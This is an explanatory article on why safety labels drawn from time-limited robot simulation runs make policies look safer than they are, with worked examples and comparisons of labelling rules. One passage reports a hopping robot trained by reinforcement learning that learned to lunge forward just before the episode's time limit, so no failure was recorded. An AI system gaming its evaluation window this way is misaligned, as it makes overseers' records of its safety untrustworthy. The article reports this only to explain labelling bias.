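# Bias in safety labels estimated from finite policy rollouts

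## What it means for a policy to be safe for all time

A safety label records whether a controlled system, such as a robot or a car, will ever fail if it continues from a given state. Engineers use these labels to train and grade safety monitors, models that warn of a failure before it happens. One common way to get the labels is to run the system many times in simulation, stop each run after a fixed number of steps, and label states "unsafe" if they led to a failure and "safe" otherwise.

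"Safe" means that a policy will never fail, but the label may be based on a run of only twenty seconds. Some policies labeled safe would have failed a second or an hour later, so their labels are wrong. A longer run can reveal a new failure but cannot undo an earlier one. The errors are therefore a bias rather than noise, because they always make policies look safer than they are.

### State, policy and safety signal

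In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid robot about the size of a child, to study how a model can learn to predict falls and collisions.

The *state*, written x, is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. In the flat-ground simulation, the robot's controller receives 123 numbers at each step: how fast the body moves and turns, the direction of gravity, the walking speed the operator requested, the position and speed of each of 37 joints, and the last action. The *policy*, written π, is the fixed rule that turns the state into the next action, here a target position for every joint. The physics then produces the next state, f(x, π(x)). A *rollout*, or *episode*, repeats this cycle from a starting state x₀ for at most T steps.

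The *safety signal*, ℓ, is a number computed from the current state alone. Above zero, a failure is happening now. For balance on flat ground, Chen and colleagues take the worse of two readings:

ℓ(x) = max { (0.2 − h) / 0.45 , (ψ − 45°) / 45° }

h is the height in metres of the robot's root, roughly its pelvis, and ψ is the body's angle from vertical. The robot scores −1 when it stands upright with its root at the normal 0.65 m. It scores −0.33 when it leans 30° with its root at 0.6 m, because the lean is closer to its limit than the height is. If the robot leans more than 45° or its root drops below 0.2 m, the score is positive and the robot counts as fallen, even if it hasn't hit the floor.

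None of this looks ahead. The *safety value*, V, does:

V(x_t) = sup { ℓ(x_k) : k ≥ t }

V is the supremum of the safety signal ℓ under the policy from x_t onwards, meaning the smallest number that no value of the signal exceeds. The formula uses a supremum rather than a maximum because an infinite sequence need not have a largest value. A state is *persistently safe* when V is zero or less, which means that ℓ never goes above zero from that state onwards. If V is positive, the robot will fail after a finite number of steps, called its *time to failure*. For a persistently safe state, the time to failure is infinite.

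Suppose the robot stumbles and recovers, and the signal is −1, −0.6, −0.1, −0.5, −1 and then stays at −1 forever. Before the stumble, V is already −0.1 because the worst moment still lies ahead. Once the robot has recovered, V drops to −1. V therefore shows how close the robot will come to failing, as well as whether it will fail. A value of −0.1 means that the robot will at some point come within 4.5° of its lean limit.

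### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People use the word "safe" for at least four different claims about such a robot.

| Claim | In symbols | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The state is safe now | ℓ(x₀) ≤ 0 | one moment |
| The episode had no failure | ℓ(x_k) ≤ 0 for k = 0, …, T | one run, up to step T |
| The state is persistently safe | V(x₀) ≤ 0 | one run, for ever |
| The policy is safe from every start that matters | V(x) ≤ 0 for every x in a set X₀ | every run from X₀, for ever |

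Each claim implies the ones above it, for a start in X₀. None implies the ones below.

A robot that is toppling forward, leaning 40° and turning at 100° a second, has a safety signal of −0.11, so it is safe now. If the policy cannot stop the rotation, the robot will cross 45° a twentieth of a second later, so V is positive at this state. Every fall passes through states that are safe at the moment but have a positive V.

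In *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) simulated a simpler machine, a hopper made of a point mass on a springy leg. They described its state at the top of each hop by a single number, the share of its energy that came from height rather than forward speed. The only choice at each hop was the angle of the leg at landing, between 0° and 30°. When this share was below 0.675, every angle led either to an immediate fall or to a lower hop, and so eventually to a fall. Such a hopper can still complete several more hops normally after its fall has become certain.

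Heim and Spröwitz's *viability kernel* is the set of states from which at least one course of action avoids failure forever. Persistent safety is slightly different because it depends on what one particular policy will do. A policy can fall from a state that a better one would have survived, and that state is then viable but not persistently safe. The word "recoverable" could refer to either property.

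The same ambiguity appears when engineers try to mark when a fall becomes inevitable. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a fall predictor for the same G1 model and found that the transition from recoverable imbalance to certain fall was gradual. It labelled the first two thirds of each recorded fall as safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling, and excluded the stretch in between from training. This convention is sensible for a device that must not raise false alarms, but it does not locate the point where V changes sign. With a fixed policy, deterministic physics and no further disturbance, every state either leads to a fall or does not, so there is no middle stretch. The transition becomes gradual when more pushes and slips may still occur.

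An episode can also end without a failure in a state from which failure is inevitable. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hopping robot by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. They rewarded it over a fixed 300 steps and gave it the remaining time as an input. The robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, since falling after the last step did not reduce its reward. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish" and note that the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but the record of such an episode contains no failure.

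For a policy as a whole to be safe for all time, safety must hold from every allowed starting state as well as at every future step. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker consider a system that can start anywhere in a set X₀ and meet any disturbance from a permitted range at each step, and they define it as safe only if no trajectory ever reaches a bad state. In one of their examples, a car under cruise control must never hit the car in front, wherever it starts within a given region. A controller can be persistently safe from a thousand tested starts and crash from the next one. Whether a policy counts as safe also depends on the choice of X₀, since a walking policy that is safe from every upright stance may be unsafe when it starts halfway down a staircase.

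### Invariant sets

A set of states is *invariant* under a policy if a system that starts in the set and follows the policy never leaves it. That is, whenever x is in the set, the next state f(x, π(x)) is too. Control theorists rely heavily on this idea, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats safety and the invariance of a chosen set as synonyms.

The set of states that are safe now, where ℓ ≤ 0, is usually not invariant, since the toppling robot is inside it and about to leave. The set where V ≤ 0 always is. The reason takes one line. The future of the next state is the future of the present state with its first entry struck off, and striking an entry off a list cannot raise the list's supremum. So V can stay level or fall along a run but never rise, and a run that starts with V ≤ 0 keeps it. The same fact in a form that recurs throughout the field is

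V(x) = max { ℓ(x) , V(f(x, π(x))) }

which splits "the worst that will ever happen" into the worst now and the worst from the next step on.

In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), whose signal has the opposite sign, also prove that the set where V ≤ 0 is the largest invariant set free of failures. A run that starts in any invariant set where ℓ is never positive stays in that set, so ℓ stays at or below zero forever, and V ≤ 0 at the start. Every such set therefore lies inside the set where V ≤ 0. Removing the set where V ≤ 0 from the safe-now region leaves exactly the dangerous states, which are free of collision now but on course for one.

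A set of states is invariant under a policy if every step from a state in the set ends in the set. If an invariant set contains no failures, every state in it is persistently safe. Proofs that cover all time, including the one Bacci and colleagues attempt, rely on this because it lets them check single steps instead of endless rollouts. But the check must hold at every state in the set, and one rollout visits only a small fraction of them.

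### How episodes end

An episode can stop because the system reached an end state that is part of the task, such as a robot falling down, or because time ran out. *Handling Time Limits*, a guide to Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated training environments, calls the first case *termination* and uses *truncation* for a stop imposed from outside the task. In the guide, truncation also covers other outside interventions, such as halting a robot that has wandered out of bounds, but here it means only that time ran out.

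Both kinds of ending occur in the training of the physical G1's walking policy. Chen and colleagues end an episode when the base drops below 0.2 m, when the body tilts more than 0.8 radians (about 46°), or after 20 seconds, which is 1,000 control steps at 50 per second. A robot that reaches the time limit is typically in mid-stride and would take another step in the real world. Nothing in its state indicates that the episode is over.

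Before version 0.26, the library's main interface returned one signal, "done", for both kinds of ending, so programs that relied on it treated a robot stopped by the time limit as though it had reached a true end state. Pardo and colleagues call this a common mistake, but note that it is correct when a task really does end at step T. The time limit is then part of the environment, and a run of T steps is the entire future. This exception does not apply to a walking robot that people intend to keep using.

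For a safety label, it matters whether a rollout ended in a fall or at the time limit. If the robot fell at step 400, its time to failure from the start is 400 steps. If the rollout reached its time limit at step 1,000, the time to failure is more than 1,000 steps, and may be 1,001 or infinite.

### What one finite run can settle

A state is unsafe if ℓ is positive at any later step, so a single fall shows that every earlier state on the same run was unsafe, provided no outside push occurred between that state and the fall. Showing that a state is persistently safe requires ruling out a positive ℓ at every later step, which no finite run can do. A run of 1,000 steps without a fall is equally consistent with the robot walking forever and with it tripping at step 1,001.

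A longer run still leaves the time after it unobserved. Pardo and colleagues trained another hopper with a method that did not treat the time limit as a real ending, and it kept hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours. This is impressive evidence that the hopper rarely falls, but it remains logically possible that it would fall later or that it would never fall.

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, a paper on *runtime verification* (the checking of systems while they run), Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) use a logic that gives a finite observation the verdict "true" if every possible infinite continuation satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. By the definition they take from Alpern and Schneider, every violation of a *safety property*, such as "the robot never falls", shows up within some finite stretch of behaviour. The reverse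 is a *guarantee property*, such as "the robot eventually reaches the door", which a finite run can confirm but cannot refute just because the robot hasn't arrived yet. According to *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021), someone watching a system for violations of a safety property can therefore reach only two verdicts, "violated" and "inconclusive".

Amjad and colleagues use "?" to mark a place where no verdict exists yet, and they insist that it is not a third truth value. Someone who labels the end of a truncated episode "safe" replaces that "?" with "true".

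A finite run can show that a system is unsafe, but it cannot show that the system is safe for all time if the observer knows nothing beyond the run itself. Edsger Dijkstra made a similar remark about testing and bugs, and the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a program with finitely many possible inputs is an exception, because it can be tested on all of them. Knowing how a system behaves can also make it possible to confirm safety after a finite observation. In an example from Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a system idles for a while, emits either an error or a harmless signal r, and then idles forever. During the first idle period, the verdict on "no error ever occurs" is "?". Once r appears, the verdict is "true", because the observer knows that the system will only idle from then on.

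The knowledge in Bollig's example comes from a description of the system and could not have come from observing it for any length of time. A walking robot has no obvious counterpart to r. Chen and colleagues instead label their rollouts on the premise that a sufficiently trained policy will keep a robot safe if the episode ends with the robot in a safe state. They grant that this may not hold in practice.

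## How safety labels are made from rollouts

Chen and colleagues trained a walking policy for the G1, ran it thousands of times in simulation from disturbed starts, and worked backwards through each recording to label the states in it.

### Recording the rollouts

The policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards for walking and turning at the speed an operator requests and a large penalty for terminating an episode. The labels describe this policy, not the G1 robot in general.

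A competent walking robot rarely falls if nothing disturbs it, so ordinary rollouts would contain almost no failures to learn from. Each episode therefore starts with a random event that drives the robot toward an unsafe state. On flat and rough ground, there are no further disturbances, so every later state in a run that ends in a fall led to that fall.

For each task, Chen and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps each. This produced about two million recorded states, or roughly eleven hours of walking in stretches of at most 20 seconds.

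### The safety signals of the three tasks

On flat ground the signal is ℓ_flat, the measure of lean and root height defined earlier.

The rough-ground task keeps this signal and replaces the floor with slopes and stairs. The policy also receives 187 terrain heights, measured on a 17 by 11 grid of points 10 cm apart. The grid covers 1.6 m by 1 m, and the policy's input doesn't include the terrain outside it. Two robots can therefore have identical inputs but different futures if only one is about to reach a staircase.

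In the collision task the robot walks on flat ground while the simulator launches balls at it. Each ball weighs 50 g and has a radius of 10 cm. It appears 2 to 5 m away and flies at the robot's torso at 3 to 6 m/s, so the robot has between a third of a second and a little under two seconds to get out of the way. A new ball comes every 3 to 5 seconds. The signal combines balance, distance and contact:

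ℓ_dist = min { max { (d_min − d) / d_min , −1 } , 0 }

ℓ_contact = 1 if the ball touches the robot, −1 otherwise

ℓ_collision = max { ℓ_flat , ℓ_dist , ℓ_contact }

Here d is the distance to the ball and d_min is a chosen clearance. When the ball is at least twice the clearance away, the distance term is −1. It rises to −0.5 at one and a half times the clearance and to 0 at the clearance, and stays at 0 when the ball is closer. A ball that passes a centimetre from the robot's shoulder therefore scores 0, which still counts as safe. Only a touch or a loss of balance makes the signal positive.

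The physical robot has no sensor that detects contact with a ball, so for the hardware tests Chen and colleagues counted any ball within 0.3 m as a hit. They also dropped the height condition from the flat-ground signal and kept only the lean condition. As a result, "unsafe" means slightly different things in the simulation and hardware results, regardless of the time horizon. A robot that sinks to its knees with its torso upright could fail in simulation but pass on hardware, while a ball that misses by 20 cm could be safe in simulation but count as a hit on hardware.

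### From signals to labels

With ℓ computed at every step, each state x_t gets two labels:

c_t = 1 if ℓ(x_k) ≤ 0 for every k from t to T, and 0 otherwise

V̄(x_t) = max { ℓ(x_k) : k = t, …, T }

The indicator c is the yes-or-no answer, and V̄, the *empirical safety value*, is the worst signal from this state to the end of the recording. One backward pass yields both. The last state gets V̄(x_T) = ℓ(x_T), and every earlier one gets

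V̄(x_t) = max { ℓ(x_t) , V̄(x_{t+1}) }

with c_t = 1 exactly when V̄(x_t) is zero or less. This is the recursion that the true safety value V obeys, except that it starts from the last recorded state, where V would need the whole infinite future.

Suppose that a ball hits a robot which keeps its balance throughout. Five moments of the recording could look like this:

| | Ball far away | Ball close | Ball hits | Ball gone | Last state |
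|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| V̄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The hit causes the states before it to be labeled unsafe but does not affect the labels of the states after it. There can be later states because a ball that strikes the robot higher than 0.4 m does not end the episode. A fall normally does end it, leaving no later states to label.

Later states have less recording after them to support a label of 1. The recording continues for 20 seconds after step 0, but for only one second after step 950. No recording follows the last state, so its c shows only that the robot was safe at that moment.

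### The premise behind the safe labels

The labels of 1 depend on the assumption that a sufficiently trained policy keeps the robot safe after a safe ending. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are "empirical estimates that can be biased" when this assumption fails. They call the one model they train directly on V̄ a "miracle baseline", meant only for comparison, because it is generally hard to divide a robot's lifetime into episodes that each contain one event and all of its consequences.

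That remark explains why the procedure is reasonable. The 20 seconds after the opening disturbance are supposed to contain its consequences. This is plausible on flat ground, because a robot that is shoved, stumbles and returns to its normal gait has probably recovered for good.

The premise is less plausible on rough ground, where a robot can end its episode walking steadily toward a staircase that it will fall down. It fits the collision task worst, because the environment never stops launching balls and a 20-second episode fits only about four to six. If each ball has even a small chance of hitting, a hit is practically certain eventually from every state. A label of 1 at the end of such an episode means at best that the robot has avoided the balls launched so far.

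The labels also depend on what counts as "sufficiently trained". Chen and colleagues trained the physical robot's policy with varying floor friction, extra weight on the torso, and a push of up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction every five seconds. They trained the policies behind the simulation results without these variations. The flat-ground policy may therefore not have been pushed hard until labelling began.

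### Labels for a limited time

One way to avoid the premise is to label only whether the robot falls within a fixed number of steps. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, trained humanoids to do flips and needed to know, at each instant, whether to continue the flip, abort it and land on the feet, or fall in a way that protects the head and hands. They label a state 1 if the robot does not fall within the next H steps, with H set to 50 (one second). A fall means that any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground.

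Ju and colleagues made separate labels for the flipping policy and the aborting policy, since the same mid-air state can make a fall unavoidable under one but not the other. For labelling, they counted only physical falls and ignored the rule, normally used to train a flipping policy, that stops an episode as soon as the robot strays too far from the reference motion. The robot often survives such a deviation, and if it does not, the rule ends the episode before the fall.

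Their predictor, trained with a one-second label, detected 91.7% of falls, on average 0.42 seconds ahead. They also retrained the *SafeFall* predictor of Meng and colleagues on the same rollouts, varying how long before the end of a failed run the "falling" label began. It detected between 79% and 86% of falls, 0.21 to 0.32 seconds ahead. Both predictors' thresholds were set to keep false alarms at 1% or less. The comparison favours the one-second label, but the methods also weight errors differently during training, so the label may not explain all of the difference. One second is also a long window for a flip that lasts one or two seconds, whereas for a robot that has to walk all day it covers about two steps.

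Meng and colleagues have no undecided runs because all 81,920 of their recorded runs end in a fall. They label states by counting back from the moment of impact. A "safe" label in their data therefore means only that it was too early to sound the alarm, since the robot fell shortly afterwards in every case.

*Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu et al., 2026) computes nearly the same number as V̄ but draws a more modest conclusion from it. Knoedler and colleagues used the number to stop a robot arm from knocking over a cereal box. At every control step, a simulator predicts the next 100 steps under 50 sampled disturbances, assuming the arm retracts from the box. The worst predicted value determines how far the arm may follow its operator's command. They state that they neglect any violation after the last predicted step. Their formal result for the undisturbed case has the same limit. If the worst value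 is zero or less, the predicted motion avoids failure at each sampled step before the end of the horizon. The filter also repeats the calculation as the arm moves, so each prediction is needed only until the next one replaces it.

The length of the rollout matters. *GCBF+* (2024), a method for keeping groups of robots from colliding, labels states by running the latest learned policy forward for T steps, and leaves a state unlabelled when it qualifies as neither safe nor unsafe. *GCBF+* reports that the share of robots that stay safe drops sharply when T is small. The method's predecessor did not look ahead and treated every currently safe state as a safe example, including states from which no controller could have prevented a collision.

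### Labels from an emergency stop

A factory robot needs an emergency stop, but cutting the power to a humanoid makes it fall over. A humanoid needs a fallback controller that brings it to a stable stance, and a way to tell from which states this works. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called PRISM for this purpose. The paper shares three authors with *λ-Reachability* and uses the same model of robot, but its labeling rule treats an unfinished run in the opposite way.

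To label a state, they load it into a simulator, start the fallback controller and wait for at most T_max steps. The label y is

y = 1 if the robot reaches the stance at some step T ≤ T_max and is safe at every step until then, and 0 otherwise.

"Safe" covers balance, collisions and joint limits. The stance is upright, with both feet on the floor and the arms in a set position. A robot that is still shuffling toward the stance when time runs out gets a 0, as does one that has fallen. A time limit that is too short can therefore only make the robot look less safe than it is, which causes some unnecessary stops.

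The time limit doesn't undermine the label, because the question is whether the robot can stop safely within T_max steps. Simulating T_max steps can settle that, at least for that one run. Safety after that depends on the robot staying upright in its final stance. This is a far more plausible assumption than expecting a robot in mid-stride to stay upright.

The label records whether the fallback controller can stop the robot safely, not whether the working policy would fail. In Sun and colleagues' task, a robot takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it across the room and puts it down. Most unsafe labels come from states where the legs stand still and an arm hits something on its way to the final position. The working policy might have completed the same movement without trouble. Conversely, a robot walking straight toward an obstacle can still stop safely until it gets too close.

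Labels also vary by chance, because friction, contacts and disturbances differ between runs. Sun and colleagues therefore define their target as the probability of a safe stop, and each label is a single draw from it. If stops from a state succeed 70% of the time, about 30% of its labels will be 0. A network trained on enough such labels with the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes should learn to output 0.7. More data reduces the error from this noise, but more rollouts of the same length would not reduce the errors in Chen and colleagues' safe labels.

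Sun and colleagues' method takes more computing time per label because every state needs a separate fallback run, whereas Chen and colleagues get up to 1,000 labelled states from a single 20-second rollout. Sun and colleagues' largest PRISM training set in simulation had 7,339 labels.

### Leaving the ending open

The data can also record how long each rollout was observed and leave the safe or unsafe label to be decided later. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) does this for *control barrier functions*, which define a set of states that a controller can keep a system inside. Training such a function usually requires examples of safe states. The paper reports that earlier work took these from the set of starting states, assumed they were available without explaining where they came from, or ran a policy for a fixed number of steps. It was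 not clear in any of these cases that a valid barrier function could fit the examples.

From each rollout they instead store three things: the starting state x₀, the largest value of the safety signal during the run, and the final state x_T. During training, the target value for x₀ is

max { largest recorded ℓ , V̂(x_T) }

where V̂ is the model's current estimate of the safety value. If the recording contains a failure, the target is positive whatever the model estimates. If it does not, the sign depends entirely on the final state. Take a run whose worst recorded signal is −0.3. If the model puts the final state at −0.8, the target is −0.3 and the start counts as safe. If the model puts it at 0.2, the target is 0.2 and the start counts as unsafe, although the recording shows no failure. Chen and colleagues' rule gives −0.3 in both cases. Storing x_T makes the difference, because it preserves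 the fact that the run had a future, but the target is then only as good as the model's estimate of that future.

### Labels from a human observer

Sometimes nobody can write down a formula for ℓ, for instance because people disagree about how fast a drone may fly near them. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches the policy, live or in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. A run also ends when the robot reaches its goal or after T_max steps. The runs that the observer stopped are labeled unsafe and all others are labeled safe, including those that hit the time limit before the robot reached its goal.

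Unlike ℓ, an observer can look ahead and may stop a run because a crash seems imminent. Feldman and colleagues allow this, so the resulting warnings reflect the observer's caution. They label only the final state of each stopped run as unsafe, which means they do not have to decide how many of the earlier states already made a crash unavoidable. Chen and colleagues instead label all the earlier states unsafe.

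They then calibrate a warning system so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of unsafe runs. The guarantee does not depend on the safe examples being labelled correctly, so mislabelled time-outs do not invalidate it. But it covers only new runs that end under the same conditions, including the same time limit. If a drone would have crashed ten seconds after T_max, its run does not count as unsafe, and failing to warn of the crash does not count as a miss.

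The table compares the rules. For So and colleagues, "safe" and "unsafe" refer to the sign of the training target.

| Rule | Counts as safe | Counts as unsafe | Run with no verdict when time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No failure from this state to the end of the recording | A failure now or later in the recording | Safe |
| Feldman and colleagues | A run that the observer did not stop | The state at which the observer stopped a run | Safe |
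| Knoedler and colleagues | No failure in the predicted steps | A failure in the predicted steps | Safe, but only for the predicted steps |
| Ju and colleagues | No fall within the next second | A fall within the next second | Settled, unless less than a second of recording remains |
| Meng and colleagues | The first two thirds of a run that ends in a fall | The last 100 milliseconds before impact | Does not occur, since every run ends in a fall |
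| So and colleagues | No recorded failure, and an estimate of zero or less for the final state | A recorded failure, or a positive estimate for the final state | The model's estimate for the final state decides |
| Sun and colleagues | The fallback controller reaches the stance in time without a violation | Every other outcome | Unsafe |

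## What cutting an episode short does to its labels

Chen and colleagues label a state "safe" if no failure follows it in the recording. With a fixed policy, deterministic physics and no new disturbances, we can work out exactly which of these labels are wrong.

### The condition for a false-safe label

Let N(x) be the time to failure from state x. A state at step t of a T-step episode has T − t steps left before the time limit. If N(x_t) is no larger than T − t, the recording contains the failure and the state correctly gets the label "unsafe". If N(x_t) is infinite, no failure ever comes and the label "safe" is correct. That leaves the states for which

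T − t < N(x_t) < ∞

These states lead to a failure, but only after the recording has stopped, so their safe labels are false.

Suppose a robot is in a state that leads to a fall 300 steps later, and the episode ends at step 1,000. The state is labeled "unsafe" if the robot is in it at step 700 or earlier. After step 700, the same state is labeled "safe" because the episode ends before the fall.

Cutting an episode short can only mislabel unsafe states as safe, since a persistently safe state never gets the label "unsafe". This error is easier to make for states later in the episode, because the recording may end before even a failure that follows soon after. In Chen and colleagues' 2,048 runs per task, up to 102,400 states have less than one second of recording after them.

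Within a single episode, the safe labels are either all right or all wrong. Every state labelled safe leads to the last state without a failure on the way, so it is persistently safe exactly when the last state is. If the last state is wrongly labelled safe, the episode can therefore contain a thousand false labels. Two million labelled states also provide far fewer than two million independent pieces of evidence about lasting safety, because they share only 2,048 endings.

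### The error in the recorded worst value

Unlike the true safety value V, the empirical safety value V̄ leaves out everything after the recording, so

V(x_t) = max { V̄(x_t) , V(x_T) }

V̄ is therefore either correct or too low, and when it is too low, the error is V(x_T) − V̄(x_t). In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) split the value in the same way. They call the second term the "tail" and drop it, so that a safety filter can compute the first term while the robot is running. They prove that dropping the tail does no harm if the worst moment comes before the cut from every state classified as safe by the shortened calculation.

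Chen and colleagues describe the maximum over a fully observed trajectory as an unbiased target for the infinite-horizon value. By the formula above, this holds only if nothing worse happens after the last recorded step.

The value can be wrong even when the label is right. Suppose a robot stumbles early in the recording, with a signal of −0.1, and then walks steadily at −1 until the time limit. Shortly after the recording ends, it stumbles again, reaching −0.3, and it never comes closer to a fall after that. Every state is persistently safe and correctly labelled. Before the first stumble, V̄ is correct at −0.1. After it, V̄ is −1 but V is −0.3, so V̄ overstates the robot's safety margin. V̄ never rises during an episode and V(x_T) is fixed, so this error can grow but never shrink towards the end.

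### A slow drift

A hypothetical robot marches on the spot on a platform, but a small flaw in its policy moves it forward by half a millimetre at every control step, or 2.5 cm a second. Let x be its position in metres, with the edge of the platform at x = 1. Each episode starts at a uniformly random position between 0 and 1 and lasts 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds.

The robot always falls off eventually, even from x = 0, where it takes 2,000 steps to reach the edge, so no state is persistently safe. But an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the robot moves only half a metre in that time, so every episode that starts below x = 0.5 ends with the robot still on the platform. These are half of all episodes, and all their states get false-safe labels. They run for the full 1,000 steps, while the others end in a fall after 500 steps on average, so two thirds of all recorded states have a false-safe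 label.

At x = 0.8, the robot is always 400 steps from falling. Its label depends on where the episode started:

| Start | Step at which the robot reaches 0.8 | Steps left | Label at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1,000 | unsafe |
| 0.6 | 400 | 600 | unsafe |
| 0.4 | 800 | 200 | safe |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0 | safe |

Only robots that start between 0.3 and 0.8 pass through 0.8 during an episode. Those that start below 0.5 arrive with fewer than 400 steps left and get the label "safe". Their starting positions cover 0.2 of the 0.5 range, so 40% of the visits to this state have a false-safe label.

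For any position x above 0.5, the same calculation gives 2(1 − x) as the share of visits labelled "safe", which is 20% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99. Below 0.5, every visit is labelled "safe". A model that learned these shares perfectly, and called a state unsafe when most of its labels were "unsafe", would put the boundary at 0.75. It would first predict "unsafe" ten seconds before the fall, although the fall was certain from the start.

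Recording more episodes does not remove the bias. Of 2,048 episodes, 1,024 would end safely, give or take a few dozen. With a hundred times as many, the measured share of safe episodes would typically be even closer to 50%, while the true share of persistently safe starts is zero.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates a similar trap with a robot that moves on a grid and can look two squares ahead. The robot sees far enough to avoid one vat of acid, but not far enough to recognise that a conveyor belt leads unavoidably into another.

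### A fast instability

Now suppose that x is how far a robot leans, on a scale where it falls at 1, and that the lean grows by 2% at every step. A toppling body behaves roughly like this, since it falls faster the further it leans. The robot falls after 12 steps if it starts at x = 0.8 and after 233 steps if it starts at x = 0.01, and only a start at exactly 0 is persistently safe.

To outlast a 1,000-step episode, the robot must start below 1/1.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0000000025. If every start between 0 and 1 is equally likely, that happens about once in 400 million episodes. The table shows how the two systems respond to longer episodes:

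| Episode length T | Drift: episodes that end safely | Drift: recorded states with a false-safe label | Fast instability: episodes that end safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.5% | 99% | 37% |
| 250 | 87.5% | 93% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 75% | 86% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 67% | 1 in 400 million |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | about 1 in 10¹⁷ |

For a state at a given step of a given run, a longer episode can correct a false-safe label without making a correct label wrong. How much this helps depends on how the times to failure are distributed. For example, an extra ten seconds makes little difference if the remaining failures are minutes away.

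A 20-second recording can miss even a fast failure if its cause arrives late. In Chen and colleagues' collision task, balls keep coming throughout the episode. If the balls' distances and speeds are spread evenly over their ranges, a ball is in the air about a fifth of the time, so roughly one full-length episode in five ends with a ball still in flight. If that ball was going to hit, the final state is falsely labeled safe even though the hit is less than two seconds away.

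### Measured effects of a short horizon

Knoedler and colleagues tested different horizons on a simulated Segway, which had to keep its handlebar upright and stay within 2 m of its starting area's centre. Their filter predicts what a fixed policy would do from the current state and intervenes if the prediction contains a failure. With a 5-second horizon, the filter treated too many states as safe and failed to prevent violations. A 10-second horizon was enough. Extending it to 30 seconds did not visibly change the region in which the Segway stayed safe, which suggests that few failures from these states take between 10 and 30 seconds to appear. The test runs also lasted 30 seconds, so they could not reveal slower failures.

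Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, measured how short horizons affect a trained model. Each label records how safe the system stays under the best control inputs that a computer search finds, rather than under one fixed policy. If the horizon ends before an unavoidable violation appears, the label overstates safety. An incomplete search can understate safety by missing inputs that would have kept the system safe. The two errors can partly cancel, so a label with roughly the right value may still come from a horizon that is too short.

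Derajić kept the search at 40 steps for an underwater vehicle with twelve state variables and varied the length of each step. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the search covered only 0.8 seconds, which is less time than the vehicle needs to brake. Of the states that the trained model classified as safe, 3.94% then led to a violation, compared with 1.00% for the same vehicle in his main benchmark. Steps of 0.4 seconds extended the horizon to 16 seconds without adding steps to the search, but made the simulation inaccurate. The model became too conservative, and 7.02% of the states it classified as unsafe were safe in testing.

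### Contradictory labels as a diagnostic

If the same state of a deterministic system is labeled "safe" in one episode and "unsafe" in another, the safe label must be wrong. Engineers can therefore find some truncation errors by searching the existing data for these contradictions.

To find labels that truncation may have made wrong, one can compare each state labeled safe near the end of an episode with similar states near the beginning of other episodes. If the early ones tend to be labeled unsafe, truncation is a likely cause. In the drift example, visits to 0.8 are labeled unsafe up to step 600 and safe after it. This switch also gives the time to failure, which is 1,000 − 600 = 400 steps.

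A contradiction can have other causes. Robots rarely return to exactly the same state, so the search has to compare near neighbours, which may lie on opposite sides of the safety boundary. Because it takes 123 numbers to describe the robot, even the nearest neighbour may be quite different. The recorded state may also omit something, such as a staircase beyond the edge of the robot's height map. Random pushes and slips can produce contradictions too.

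Consistent labels can still be wrong. In the drift example, every visit to a position below 0.5 gets the label "safe", and all of these labels are false. They never conflict because no episode is long enough to produce an "unsafe" label there.

With a simulator, one can look for the missing contradictions by starting new episodes from the final states of safe ones. In the drift example, the surviving robots end between 0.5 and 1, and all of them fall during the next 1,000 steps. Restarting them has the same effect as running the original episodes for 2,000 steps, but uses computing time only on the undecided episodes.

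### Counting undecided runs as unsafe

The error changes direction if a run with no verdict gets the label "unsafe". Sun and colleagues do this when they test whether a fallback controller can bring a humanoid to a stable stance within T_max steps. Let M(x) be the number of steps the controller needs to reach the stance without a failure, or infinity if it never does. As an answer to whether the controller can *ever* stop the robot safely, the label is wrong exactly when

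T_max < M(x) < ∞

Cutting a run off at T_max steps gives a false-unsafe label to states from which the robot would have stopped safely with more time. This error does not grow towards the end of an episode, because every labelled state gets its own run of up to T_max steps.

The same convention would not work for persistent safety. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) distinguishes a "weak" reading of an unfinished record, which is optimistic about what comes next, from a "strong" reading, which is pessimistic. On the strong reading, no finite record can satisfy "always safe", because a failure might still follow. If every undecided run counted as unsafe, no state would ever get a safe label. The labels in the drift example would all be correct, but a robot that could march on the spot forever would also have all its states labelled unsafe.

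Sun and colleagues avoid this problem because their question has an event that settles it in the robot's favour, namely reaching the stance.

Counting all undecided runs as safe gives an upper bound on the share of persistently safe starts, and counting them all as unsafe gives a lower bound. In the drift example, these bounds are 50% and 0%. Without further knowledge of the system, any value between them is consistent with the data.

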